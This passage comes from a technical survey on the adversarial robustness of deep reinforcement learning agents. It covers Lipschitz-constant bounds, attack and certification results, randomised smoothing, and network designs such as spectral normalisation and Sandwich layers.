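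They prove that adding Gaussian noise to the state before each step makes the value function differentiable, provided that the reward is bounded and differentiable. Their formula for the gradient also bounds the slope of the value function. With rewards between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, this slope exceeds that of the reward by at most about 0.4γ/((1 − γ)σ). For σ = 0.01, this is 160 when γ = 0.8 and about 4,000 when γ = 0.99. A small amount of noise therefore makes the value function differentiable but may leave it very steep.

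*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* suggests that the distribution of returns can vary smoothly with the state even when individual trajectories diverge. The return distribution is Lipschitz if the next-state distribution is Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance with a constant K<sub>P</sub> such that γK<sub>P</sub> < 1. The paper argues that noise can make K<sub>P</sub> much smaller than the growth factor of individual trajectories, but the two are equal in a deterministic, fully observed system.

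Adding the same Gaussian noise to the next state in every state, however, leaves K<sub>P</sub> unchanged, because the distance between the means stays the same. This noise instead smooths the value by reducing the total variation distance between next-state distributions, as it did for the noisy swimmer in the previous section.

Exploration noise in the actions has a similar effect during training. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ averages the Q-function over nearby actions, which is equivalent to letting heat spread for a time σ². This averaging multiplies a ripple sin(ka) in the Q-function by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, a ripple with k = 10 keeps 61% of its height, and one with k = 100 almost disappears.

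Too much noise also erases narrow peaks, including the optimum. In their hopper experiment, training failed when σ was too small or too large. They attribute the difficulty of quadrotor control to the same effect, because good policies occupy a very small region. Agents also commonly switch this noise off after training, which removes the smoothing, as with the SAC walker whose runs separated after a change of 0.0005 degrees.

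## Measuring how sensitive trained agents are

The certificates in the earlier sections all need a value for L, or for how far a perturbation can move the policy. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard in general, as Luo and colleagues note, so practical methods give an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate without a guarantee. An upper bound can support a certificate, while a lower bound proves that the network is at least that sensitive somewhere. The network may be far more sensitive at unchecked inputs.

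### Upper and lower bounds for one small network

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$f(x) = 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.51).$$

For x between 0 and 1, the output is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.51, and then stays at 1. The Lipschitz constant is 100, but the slope is zero outside an interval of width 0.01.

The product bound is 200, because the two weight matrices have spectral norms of √2 and 100√2. Power iteration is the usual way to find the spectral norm of a large matrix W. It starts from a random vector and multiplies it alternately by W and its transpose, rescaling each time, which turns the vector towards the direction W stretches most. Each round takes two matrix–vector products. For diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, starting from (1, 1) gives estimates of 1.84, 1.988 and 1.9993 after one, two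 and three rounds. Because the estimates approach the spectral norm from below, stopping too early can make their product too small to be a valid upper bound.

SeqLip refines the product bound by accounting for how well the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. For the earlier two-layer network with weights diag(2, 1) and (0, 3), the true constant is 3 and the product bound is 6. The SeqLip formula in the survey by Luo and colleagues gives about 4.2.

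LipSDP is a convex relaxation, which means it replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the true Lipschitz constant. It uses only the weights and the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. For the example it gives 100, the exact answer, because it accounts for the opposite weights of the two units. Its drawback is that the matrix it optimises over has a row for every input and hidden unit, or about 37,000 rows for the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues. LipMIP is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region, but it has to determine which units are on and off, and the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit.

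Interval bounds give an upper limit on how far the output can move while the input stays within ε of a given point. The method computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as two passes through the network. For x between 0.7 and 0.9, one ReLU output in the example lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.19 and 0.39. Treating these ranges as independent gives an output between −19 and 21, although the true output is 1 throughout.

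Linear relaxations such as CROWN avoid this mistake by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves the units' dependence on a common input. Here they give exactly 1. They take more computation than interval bounds but are practical for small networks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained policies with two layers of 64 units on a simulated running robot. For one method that relies on relaxations, computing them took about 27% of the training time.

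The largest Jacobian norm found by sampling inputs is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. In the example, 100 random inputs miss the steep interval 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. Each input needs a forward pass and one backward pass per output. CLEVER, a method for classifiers, fits a distribution to the largest sampled slopes and extrapolates to the maximum. Its estimates are often close, but they come with no guarantee.

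A search for the worst perturbation of a given input also gives a lower bound, and how tight it is depends on the search. At x = 0.495, an error of 0.01 can change the example's output by 0.5. But the slope there is 0, so a search that follows the slope never moves and finds no change.

| Method | Kind of answer | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | Upper bound on L | 200 |
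| LipSDP | Upper bound on L | 100 |
| Interval bounds, x from 0.7 to 0.9 | Upper bound on the output's range | 40 (true range 0) |
| CROWN, x from 0.7 to 0.9 | Upper bound on the output's range | 0 |
| Slopes at 100 random inputs | Lower bound on L | 100, or 0 with probability 37% |
| Slope-following search at x = 0.495, ε = 0.01 | Lower bound on the output change | 0 (true change 0.5) |

The upper and lower bounds on a real network's Lipschitz constant can be far apart. Khromov and Singh found a gap of 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50.

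### Random noise and the worst case

Testing an agent with random noise is easy, but it can badly understate the effect of the worst perturbation of the same size. Suppose that a Q-value is close to linear around the current observation, with gradient g. A perturbation δ then changes it by about the sum of g<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub> over all inputs. If each input can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation gives every δ<sub>i</sub> the same sign as g<sub>i</sub>, and the terms add up to

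$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is only ε‖g‖₂. For n inputs, the worst-case change, ε‖g‖₁, is at most √n times as large, and it reaches that limit when all the entries of g have the same absolute value. For the Atari network, which has 28,224 inputs, √n is 168.

For instance, suppose every entry of g has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one level of pixel brightness. The worst perturbation then changes the Q-value by 1.1, while a typical random one changes it by 0.0066. Trying more random perturbations hardly helps, because only about one in 3.5 million raises the Q-value by five standard deviations or more, and five standard deviations is about a thirtieth of the worst case.

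The ratio is smaller if the network relies on few pixels. If the gradient is confined to 100 pixels, the ratio is at most 10. In Cart Pole, which has four inputs, it is at most 2.

The gap can widen over time. In the previous section's example with a growth factor of B = 1, errors that each move the state by 1 unit can add up to 100 units after 100 steps. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 10 units.

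### Trained agents under perturbation

Tests of this kind go back to at least 2017, when Huang and colleagues showed that small crafted perturbations could sharply reduce the scores of several kinds of deep reinforcement learning agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared random noise with several searches on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, but used only searched perturbations on Atari games. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) ran similar tests on Cart Pole and a small navigation task. None of the agents in the table were trained specifically for robustness, and ε limits the change in each input separately. The MuJoCo observations are normalised, so ε has no physical unit there.

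| Agent and task | ε | Return without perturbation | With random noise | With searched perturbations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PPO, Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DQN, Pong | 1/255 | 21 | not given | −21 | Zhang and colleagues |
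| DQN, Freeway | 1/255 | 34 | not given | 0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DQN, navigation | 0.25 | 4.1 | 4.3 | −20.8 | Venkatesh and colleagues |
| DQN, Cart Pole | 0.05 | 500 | 291 | 300 | Venkatesh and colleagues |

On the three robots, random noise reduced the agent's return by at most 8%, while the perturbations found by the strongest search reduced it by 77% to 83%. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level lowered the agent's score from the highest possible to the lowest.

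Cart Pole is the exception, since random noise did as much damage as the search. This fits the limit of 2 for four inputs, although the search was also weak, trying only 32 random candidates per step. The noise was large for the task, since an error of 0.05 radians in the pole's angle is 2.9 degrees, about a quarter of the tilt that ends the episode. The five agents all scored 500 without noise, but their scores under noise had a standard deviation of 181, so an agent's ordinary return can be a poor predictor of its robustness.

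The navigation agent observes only two coordinates, so the √n argument cannot explain why its return dropped from 4.1 to −20.8. The search lowered the return by choosing errors that led to low-value actions. A standard gradient-based attack on the same agent changed the greedy action in 28% of the states visited, yet the return stayed at 4.1. This is consistent with the earlier bound on the loss in value from a changed action, since many changed actions are nearly as good as the original.

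The effect also varies with the task. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (*RoAd-RL*, 2026) tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents with ε from 0 to 0.05 and averaged the return over this range. In Lunar Lander, the strongest of three attacks reduced this average to 59% of the unperturbed return for SAC and to 79% for DQN. In a highway driving task, no attack reduced it by more than about 3%.

Two of their results show how a robustness score can mislead. PPO's average in Lunar Lander rose by 28% to 47% under attack, but its policy was so poor that noise could improve it. In the highway task, PPO's return stayed the same to three decimal places under every attack and every filter they applied to its observations. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would give this result.

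### How hard to search

An agent's return under any one attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, so testing with weak attacks makes the agent look more robust than it is. The strongest attackers are usually networks trained against the agent, and their strength depends on their training settings. Andam and colleagues tested six agents, each trained with a different robustness method, against 432 versions of one kind of attacker. The strongest 5% against one agent overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

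They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. This took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task. The table shows the return without perturbation and the lowest return under any attacker for three of the methods. Advis is their own method. SA-Reg, from Zhang and colleagues, penalises a policy for changing its action distribution under perturbation, and WocaR-RL also estimates worst-case returns during training.

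| Task | ε | SA-Reg | WocaR-RL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 5,666 → −89 | 4,781 → 4,111 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 3,317 → 596 | 2,600 → 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,129 → 401 | 6,403 → 185 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR-RL had the highest ordinary return of all six methods and the lowest under attack. SA-Reg's return under attack in Walker2d, 401, is also far below the 2,076 and 2,468 that Zhang and colleagues reported for two versions of their method at the same ε. The larger set of attackers may explain much of the difference, but the simulator version and the training code also differed. The new returns under attack could still be too high, because Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings by its results against the same attackers.

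The harm an attack does also depends on what the attacker knows. Some agents in the study by Venkatesh and colleagues keep a list of the states they could be in, given their past observations and actions. In a small gridworld, one such agent averaged −159 against attackers that could not see the list and −435 against attackers that could.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues modeled perturbed observations with the state-adversarial Markov decision process (MDP), an ordinary MDP with an added adversary. The adversary replaces each state s with a false observation from a permitted set B(s), such as all observations within ε of s. The agent chooses its action based on the false observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

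For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. In a small problem, we can compute the worst-case return exactly by repeatedly updating the value of every state. In a large problem, we can train a second agent as the adversary, as Andam and colleagues did thousands of times.

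Finding the best policy is harder. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an adversary takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 per step, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the adversary may report any state as any other, it can make the agent choose the wrong action every time, and the return is 0. An agent that ignores its observations and flips a coin earns 50 from every state. One that always takes action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy in this example is best from every state, and that no deterministic policy does at least as well as coin flipping from every state.

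They also bound how much return an adversary can take from a given policy:

$$\max_s\big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le 2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) R_{\max}\,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here Ṽ is the value under the worst adversary and R<sub>max</sub> is the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 R<sub>max</sub> times the total variation distance. Since that distance is at most √(KL/2), the bound is at most about 14,000 R<sub>max</sub> times the square root of the KL divergence, which is easier to compute for Gaussian policies. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of its two terms. Restoring it changes the multiplier to 2R<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 R<sub>max</sub>, as in the corrected bound in the previous section.

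Like that bound, this one is informative only if the perturbation moves less than 1% of the probability, but the limit applies in every state, not just on average. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed σ, the mean may shift by at most about 0.025σ. For a greedy policy, the total variation distance is 0 or 1, so if the adversary can change the action in even one state, the bound is about a hundred times the largest possible loss. The bound's practical use has been to motivate training penalties such as SA-Reg.

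### Certifying a discrete action

An action is certified at ε if it is proven that no perturbation of size ε or less can change it. The 2Lε margin certificate can prove this, but interval bounds or linear relaxations around the current observation are usually tighter. These two methods certify the greedy action if the lower bound on its Q-value exceeds the upper bound on the Q-value of every other action.

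As with the margin certificate, bounding the difference between two Q-values directly is better still. The earlier Cart Pole head has Q-values 10φ₁ + φ₂ for left and 10φ₁ − φ₂ for right. Suppose φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0.3, and each feature can change by 0.1. The value of left then lies between 9.2 and 11.4 and that of right between 8.6 and 10.8. These ranges overlap, so they don't certify either action. But the difference, 2φ₂, lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so it is always positive, which certifies left.

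Zhang and colleagues measured the share of certified actions in four Atari games at ε = 1/255. For an ordinary DQN agent, the share was 0% in every game. The table shows the results for an agent they trained with relaxation bounds.

| Game | Certified actions | Return without perturbation | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
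| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

In RoadRunner, more than half the actions lack a certificate, but the attacks did not lower the return. Either the bounds are too loose to certify actions that are safe, or the attacks missed the harmful perturbations. In Pong, an agent trained against searched perturbations instead of relaxation bounds also kept its score of 21 under attack, although 0% of its actions were certified.

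If every action in an episode is certified, the perturbed agent takes the same actions and earns the same return, provided the game's own randomness is also the same. The guarantee is much weaker if even a small share of actions is uncertified. When 98.4% are certified, an episode of 1,000 steps has 16 uncertified decisions, and after one changed action the agent may enter states that the certificates never covered. To certify the return, we would have to follow every alternative. Two possible actions at each of the 16 decisions give 65,536 branches, and new uncertified decisions can appear in any of them.

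An agent can also use lower bounds to choose its actions. CARRL, a method from 2020, takes the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value across all states within ε of the observation. Venkatesh and colleagues applied a similar rule to their list of possible states. Under the matched search in the navigation task, the return rose from −20.8 for the ordinary agent to 2.0. Under random noise in Cart Pole, it rose from 291 to 484. In both tasks, the agent needed an exact model of the dynamics to track the possible states.

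Such caution can hurt performance. In the small gridworld, where a perturbation could shift the observed position by a whole cell, the rule scored an average of −687 without an attacker, compared with 7 for an ordinary agent. About 70% of the rule's episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit without reaching the goal or the trap.

### Bounding a continuous action

A continuous action usually changes a little whenever the observation does, so a certificate can only give a range that contains the action. Suppose the controller is tanh(20θ) and the sensor reads θ = 0.02 radians with an error of up to 0.01. The push the controller would choose for the true angle is then between 0.20 and 0.54. If the sensor reads θ = 0.2 with the same error, the push is between 0.9990 and 0.9996.

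Any change in action, however small, can change the return. Even a small change can cause a large loss if the dynamics amplify it, as in the previous section, or if the reward changes abruptly with the action. Zhang and colleagues computed upper bounds on the change in action for DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, on five control tasks. Adding their penalty during training made these bounds several times smaller on every task.

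### Randomised smoothing and whole-episode return

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate by adding Gaussian noise to the observations on purpose. CROP, a 2022 framework that Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) describe in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, averages each Q-value over noise with standard deviation σ. The averaged Q-values are Lipschitz even if the network's own Q-values jump. Let q₁ and q₂ be the highest and second-highest averaged Q-values, rescaled so that the possible range runs from 0 to 1. The greedy action is safe from any perturbation of Euclidean size below

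$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, the values 0.6 and 0.5 give a radius of 0.006. The values 0.99 and 0.89 have the same gap but give 0.027, because an average close to the top of the range can't fall quickly.

The same idea gives a lower bound on the return of a whole episode without examining individual actions. Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise by a distance b changes its distribution by a total variation distance of

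$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

The expected return can therefore fall by at most this fraction of the return's range. Suppose a CartPole agent averages 480 out of 500 steps while acting on noisy observations.

| b/σ | Largest share of the probability that moves | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 460 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 381 |
| 1 | 38% | 289 |
| 2 | 68% | 139 |
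| 4 | 95% | 3 |

Here, b measures the total perturbation over the episode, whereas ε in the attack experiments limits each step. An error of 0.05 in every Cart Pole reading has a Euclidean size of 0.1 per step and about 2.2 over 500 steps. With σ = 0.05, b/σ is about 45 and the guarantee is vacuous. Raising σ to 2.2 would reduce the ratio to about 1, but the noise would then be much larger than the pole's angle, which never exceeds 0.21 radians during an episode.

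Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation when they compute their certificates. They base this on work by Kumar and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, for smoothing with Gaussian noise, an adversary with a fixed total budget cannot weaken the certificate further by spreading that budget over later steps. A sensor with a fixed error at every step quickly uses up such a budget.

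These certificates hold only for the agent that acts with the added noise. They also hold only with high probability, because the agent's expected return has to be estimated from sampled episodes. At 99% confidence, the margin Li and colleagues subtract for sampling error is about 5% of the range of possible returns with 1,000 episodes and 1.6% with 10,000.

They focus mainly on agents that avoid variable returns. In Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and a machine-replacement problem, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for larger perturbations. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious, and the bounds fell.

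## Training networks with smaller Lipschitz constants

An agent's certificates get stronger if its Lipschitz constant shrinks while its action gaps stay the same. Researchers have tried to lower the constant by dividing weight matrices by their spectral norms, by building networks from layers whose Lipschitz constants cannot exceed a chosen bound, and by adding a training penalty for large output changes between nearby inputs. Building the network from bounded layers bounds its global constant. Dividing by the spectral norm does so only if every layer is normalized, which is rare in reinforcement learning agents. The penalties bound neither the global nor the local constant.

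### Dividing weights by their spectral norm

Luo and colleagues describe two ways to reduce a layer's spectral norm. One adds the squared spectral norms of all layers to the training loss, which penalises large norms but does not cap them. The other, spectral normalisation, replaces the weight matrix W with W/‖W‖₂, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. For example, diag(2, 1) becomes diag(1, 0.5).

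On each forward pass, the network estimates the spectral norm of its weight matrix W with one round of power iteration, starting from the vector it kept from the previous pass. It computes its output using W divided by this estimate, and the optimiser then updates the original W.

If an agent normalises every layer, including the head, and its activations are non-expansions, the product bound on the global constant is 1. Normalising only one layer removes one factor from the product, but the weights of the other layers can still grow, so neither the global nor the local constant has a fixed limit.

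In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) normalised only the layer before the output layer in DQN and C51, and tested both agents on 54 Atari games. C51 has the categorical value head described earlier. Scores in the table are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 100.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
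| DQN, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalised | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow (C51 with several other improvements) | 855 | 227 |

A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, but the median also rose for both agents. Normalising one layer lowered the score in only 3 of the 54 games for DQN and in 11 for C51. Normalising all the layers hurt performance. Gogianu and colleagues were not surprised, because the true Q-function need not be smooth. In Pong, for example, a wrong move loses the point when the ball is close to the paddle but may not matter one step earlier.

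Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, used the method to train deeper networks. They took a SAC agent that learns from images, gave it deep heads with residual blocks and layer normalisation, and tested it on 15 control tasks with ten random seeds each. The deeper heads often lowered the return. In one task where the deeper heads failed, the critic's training loss rose, whereas overfitting would have lowered it, and the gradients grew and spiked.

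Applying spectral normalisation to all but the first and last linear layers of the heads made training stable. The deep networks did better with it than without it on nearly every task, and on most tasks they beat the original agent and Dreamer, a leading model-based method.

Bjorck and colleagues argue that the instability came from the critic's gradient with respect to the action, which trains the actor. If the critic has Lipschitz constant L, the norm of this gradient is at most L. However, their network's Lipschitz constant has no fixed bound, because the weights of the first and last layers can grow and the layer normalisation inside each block can be very steep.

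### Higher scores without a smoother network

Gogianu and colleagues also tested whether smoothness explained their gains. They trained 2,400 agents on simplified versions of Atari games and recorded the largest gradient of the Q-values with respect to the state over 100,000 steps. Normalised networks were often steeper than ordinary ones but still scored higher. Smoother networks tended to score higher in Space Invaders, but in Breakout there was no correlation. A carefully tuned penalty on the gradient generally hurt performance and at best made no difference.

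Their explanation concerns the size of the parameter updates. Let ρ be the product of the normalised layers' spectral norms before normalisation. If the biases in the later layers shrink in proportion, normalising the weights of a ReLU network divides its output by exactly ρ. The gradients that reach the optimiser therefore also shrink by a factor of about ρ.

To isolate this effect, they kept the ordinary network and divided only its gradients by ρ. With Adam, the optimiser they used, each update is

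$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + c},$$

where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and c is a small constant. Dividing the gradients by ρ divides both m and √v by ρ, so the update becomes

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \rho c}.$$

The only change is that c is multiplied by ρ. If √v = 0.001, c = 0.0001 and ρ = 10, the update shrinks to 55% of its former size. It shrinks further as the weights grow, so the method acts like an automatic schedule for the update size.

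This change to the updates recovered most of the gain from spectral normalisation in the simplified games. It also improved the scores when ρ included the norms of all hidden layers, a setting in which agents with spectral normalisation failed to train. The modified agents had no limit on their Lipschitz constants, so a higher score after spectral normalisation is not evidence that smoothness helped. The same doubt applies to Bjorck and colleagues' results with deeper networks, since normalisation changes the updates there too.

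More recent results also show that the gain from normalisation depends on the rest of the network. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) normalised actors and critics on 15 MetaWorld robot-arm tasks and 15 DeepMind Control tasks. Normalisation noticeably improved networks whose activations are ratios of polynomials with constrained coefficients, and these networks outperformed ReLU networks with the same normalisation on both sets of tasks. When the agents also reset their weights from time to time, the same networks did best on MetaWorld and were competitive with the best alternatives on DeepMind Control.

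### Layers that satisfy a chosen bound

Applying spectral normalisation to every layer for robustness often makes the network much flatter than the Lipschitz bound requires. For example, the normalised layers diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1) each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but together they halve every input. This shrinkage compounds over many layers, and the network may become too flat to represent a good policy.

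Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared spectral normalisation with three other designs. All four produce layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying both the input and the output of the network by √K then bounds its global Lipschitz constant by K in the Euclidean norm, whatever the weights.

Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers rescale each column of W separately. They divide column i by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of W<sup>⊤</sup>W, which turns diag(2, 1) into the identity matrix instead of diag(1, 0.5). (The formula in the paper multiplies by this number instead of dividing, which would give diag(4, 1).) Cayley layers use a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that leaves the length of every vector unchanged. For example,

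$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates every input by 90 degrees.

The Sandwich layer places the activation between two weight matrices and bounds all three together:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{2}\,A^\top \Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\right).$$

Here σ is the activation, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and A and B satisfy AA<sup>⊤</sup> + BB<sup>⊤</sup> = I. If A = B = I/√2 and Ψ = diag(10, 1), the first matrix is diag(0.1, 1) and the second is diag(10, 1). The product of their spectral norms is 10, but with ReLU and no bias the layer computes ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Spectral normalisation would shrink the second matrix to diag(1, 0.1), which would scale both outputs down to a tenth of their size.

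Barbara and colleagues trained PPO policies on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The table gives averages over four training runs for each network. The attack columns show the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose, so larger numbers mean a more robust policy.

| Network | Chosen bound | Steepest slope found | Score | Euclidean attack | Largest change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
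| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.1 | −18.7 | never won | never won |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

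With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the Sandwich policy scored 0.6 points less than the ordinary network, but defeating it required an attack at least ten times larger in Euclidean norm. With a bound of 100, the spectrally normalised and Sandwich policies had almost the same steepest slope, about 42, but the Sandwich policy scored 5 points more and withstood attacks twice as large. The steepest slope is therefore a poor guide to quality when comparing networks with different types of layer. The attack sizes may be overestimates, because the search for attacks maximised the change in the policy's output instead of minimising the score.

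Barbara and colleagues also tested a pendulum that the agent must swing upright and hold there. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions. With a Lipschitz bound of 4, a Sandwich policy earned a reward of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network. The Sandwich policy kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 seconds or an attack of size 0.11, while the unconstrained policy failed in both cases.

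*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a global bound to behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded data. The network rescales each weight matrix so that its largest row sum of absolute values equals a learned positive number. This row sum is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, so the product of the learned numbers bounds the global constant. Training adds a penalty only if the product exceeds a chosen target. The table compares ordinary and bounded networks by their return without noise and their lowest average return under three kinds of noise and attack.

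| Task | Error size | Target bound | Ordinary network | Bounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 → 889 | 3,330 → 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 → 1,394 | 4,370 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 → 2,348 | 5,313 → 3,548 |
| Cart Pole | 0.10 | 10 | 483 → 186 | 473 → 207 |

Without noise, the bounded networks lost at most 2% of their return. Under attack, they did better on every task, though the gain in Cart Pole was small. The certificate is too weak to explain these gains. In Cart Pole, a Lipschitz bound of 10 and an observation error of 0.1 allow the action scores to change by 1, which can shift half of the probability between actions. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss in return is informative only when less than 1% of the probability shifts.

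### SortRL, a non-expansion trained by imitation

SortRL, the agent of Nie and colleagues introduced earlier, scores the actions with a network called SortNet. Each unit in a SortNet layer adds its own bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and outputs a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_i (1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\,\big|x + b\big|_{[i]},$$

where [i] marks the i-th largest entry and ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (not the product of norms above). With ρ = 0.3 the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on.

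If no input changes by more than η, no entry of |x + b| changes by more than η, and neither does the k-th largest entry for any k. The weights add up to less than 1, so the output changes by at most η. Each layer is therefore a non-expansion in the maximum norm, and so is the whole network. Training changes only the biases, so the network remains a non-expansion.

SortNet layers are hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their outputs are never negative, so an offset builds up from layer to layer. Removing it requires a stable estimate of each layer's average output, which is hard to get during reinforcement learning because the data keep changing. Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary teacher, such as a DQN agent, and record 100,000 game screens with the teacher's actions. They then train the SortNet to choose the same actions, with a second loss term that widens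 the action gap wherever the SortNet agrees with the teacher and the gap is below a threshold.

The agents were attacked with a ten-step gradient search that tried to change the chosen action. The table shows the returns at each perturbation size ε and includes RADIAL, an earlier method that trains ordinary networks using bounds on their outputs.

| Game and agent | ε = 0 | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
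|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway, RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway, SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner, SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
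| BankHeist, DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| BankHeist, SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,315 | 1,318 |

SortRL kept almost all of its return in every game. In Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, it scored 9.10 at every ε, while the teacher's score fell from 8.69 to 3.42. It scored only about 4.65 on levels it had not trained on, so its robustness to perturbed pixels did not extend to new levels. At ε = 1/255, between 99.7% and 100% of SortRL's actions in the four Atari games were certified. The returns at larger ε were measured under one fairly weak attack, and a stronger one might lower them.

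### Penalties on output change

Smooth-control methods for robots usually leave the network as it is and add a penalty to the actor's loss. An early one, CAPS (2021), penalises the squared difference between the mean actions at successive states, and between those at a state and a randomly perturbed copy of it. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argues that this can over-smooth the policy, and proposes a penalty that weakens with distance. For each stored transition from s to s′, L2C2 works as follows:

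1. Draw a point s̃ from the box centred on s that has s′ as one of its corners.
2. Measure the distance between the action distributions at s and s̃.
3. Multiply it by a weight that falls from 1 when s̃ is at s to 0.01 when s̃ is at the edge of the box.
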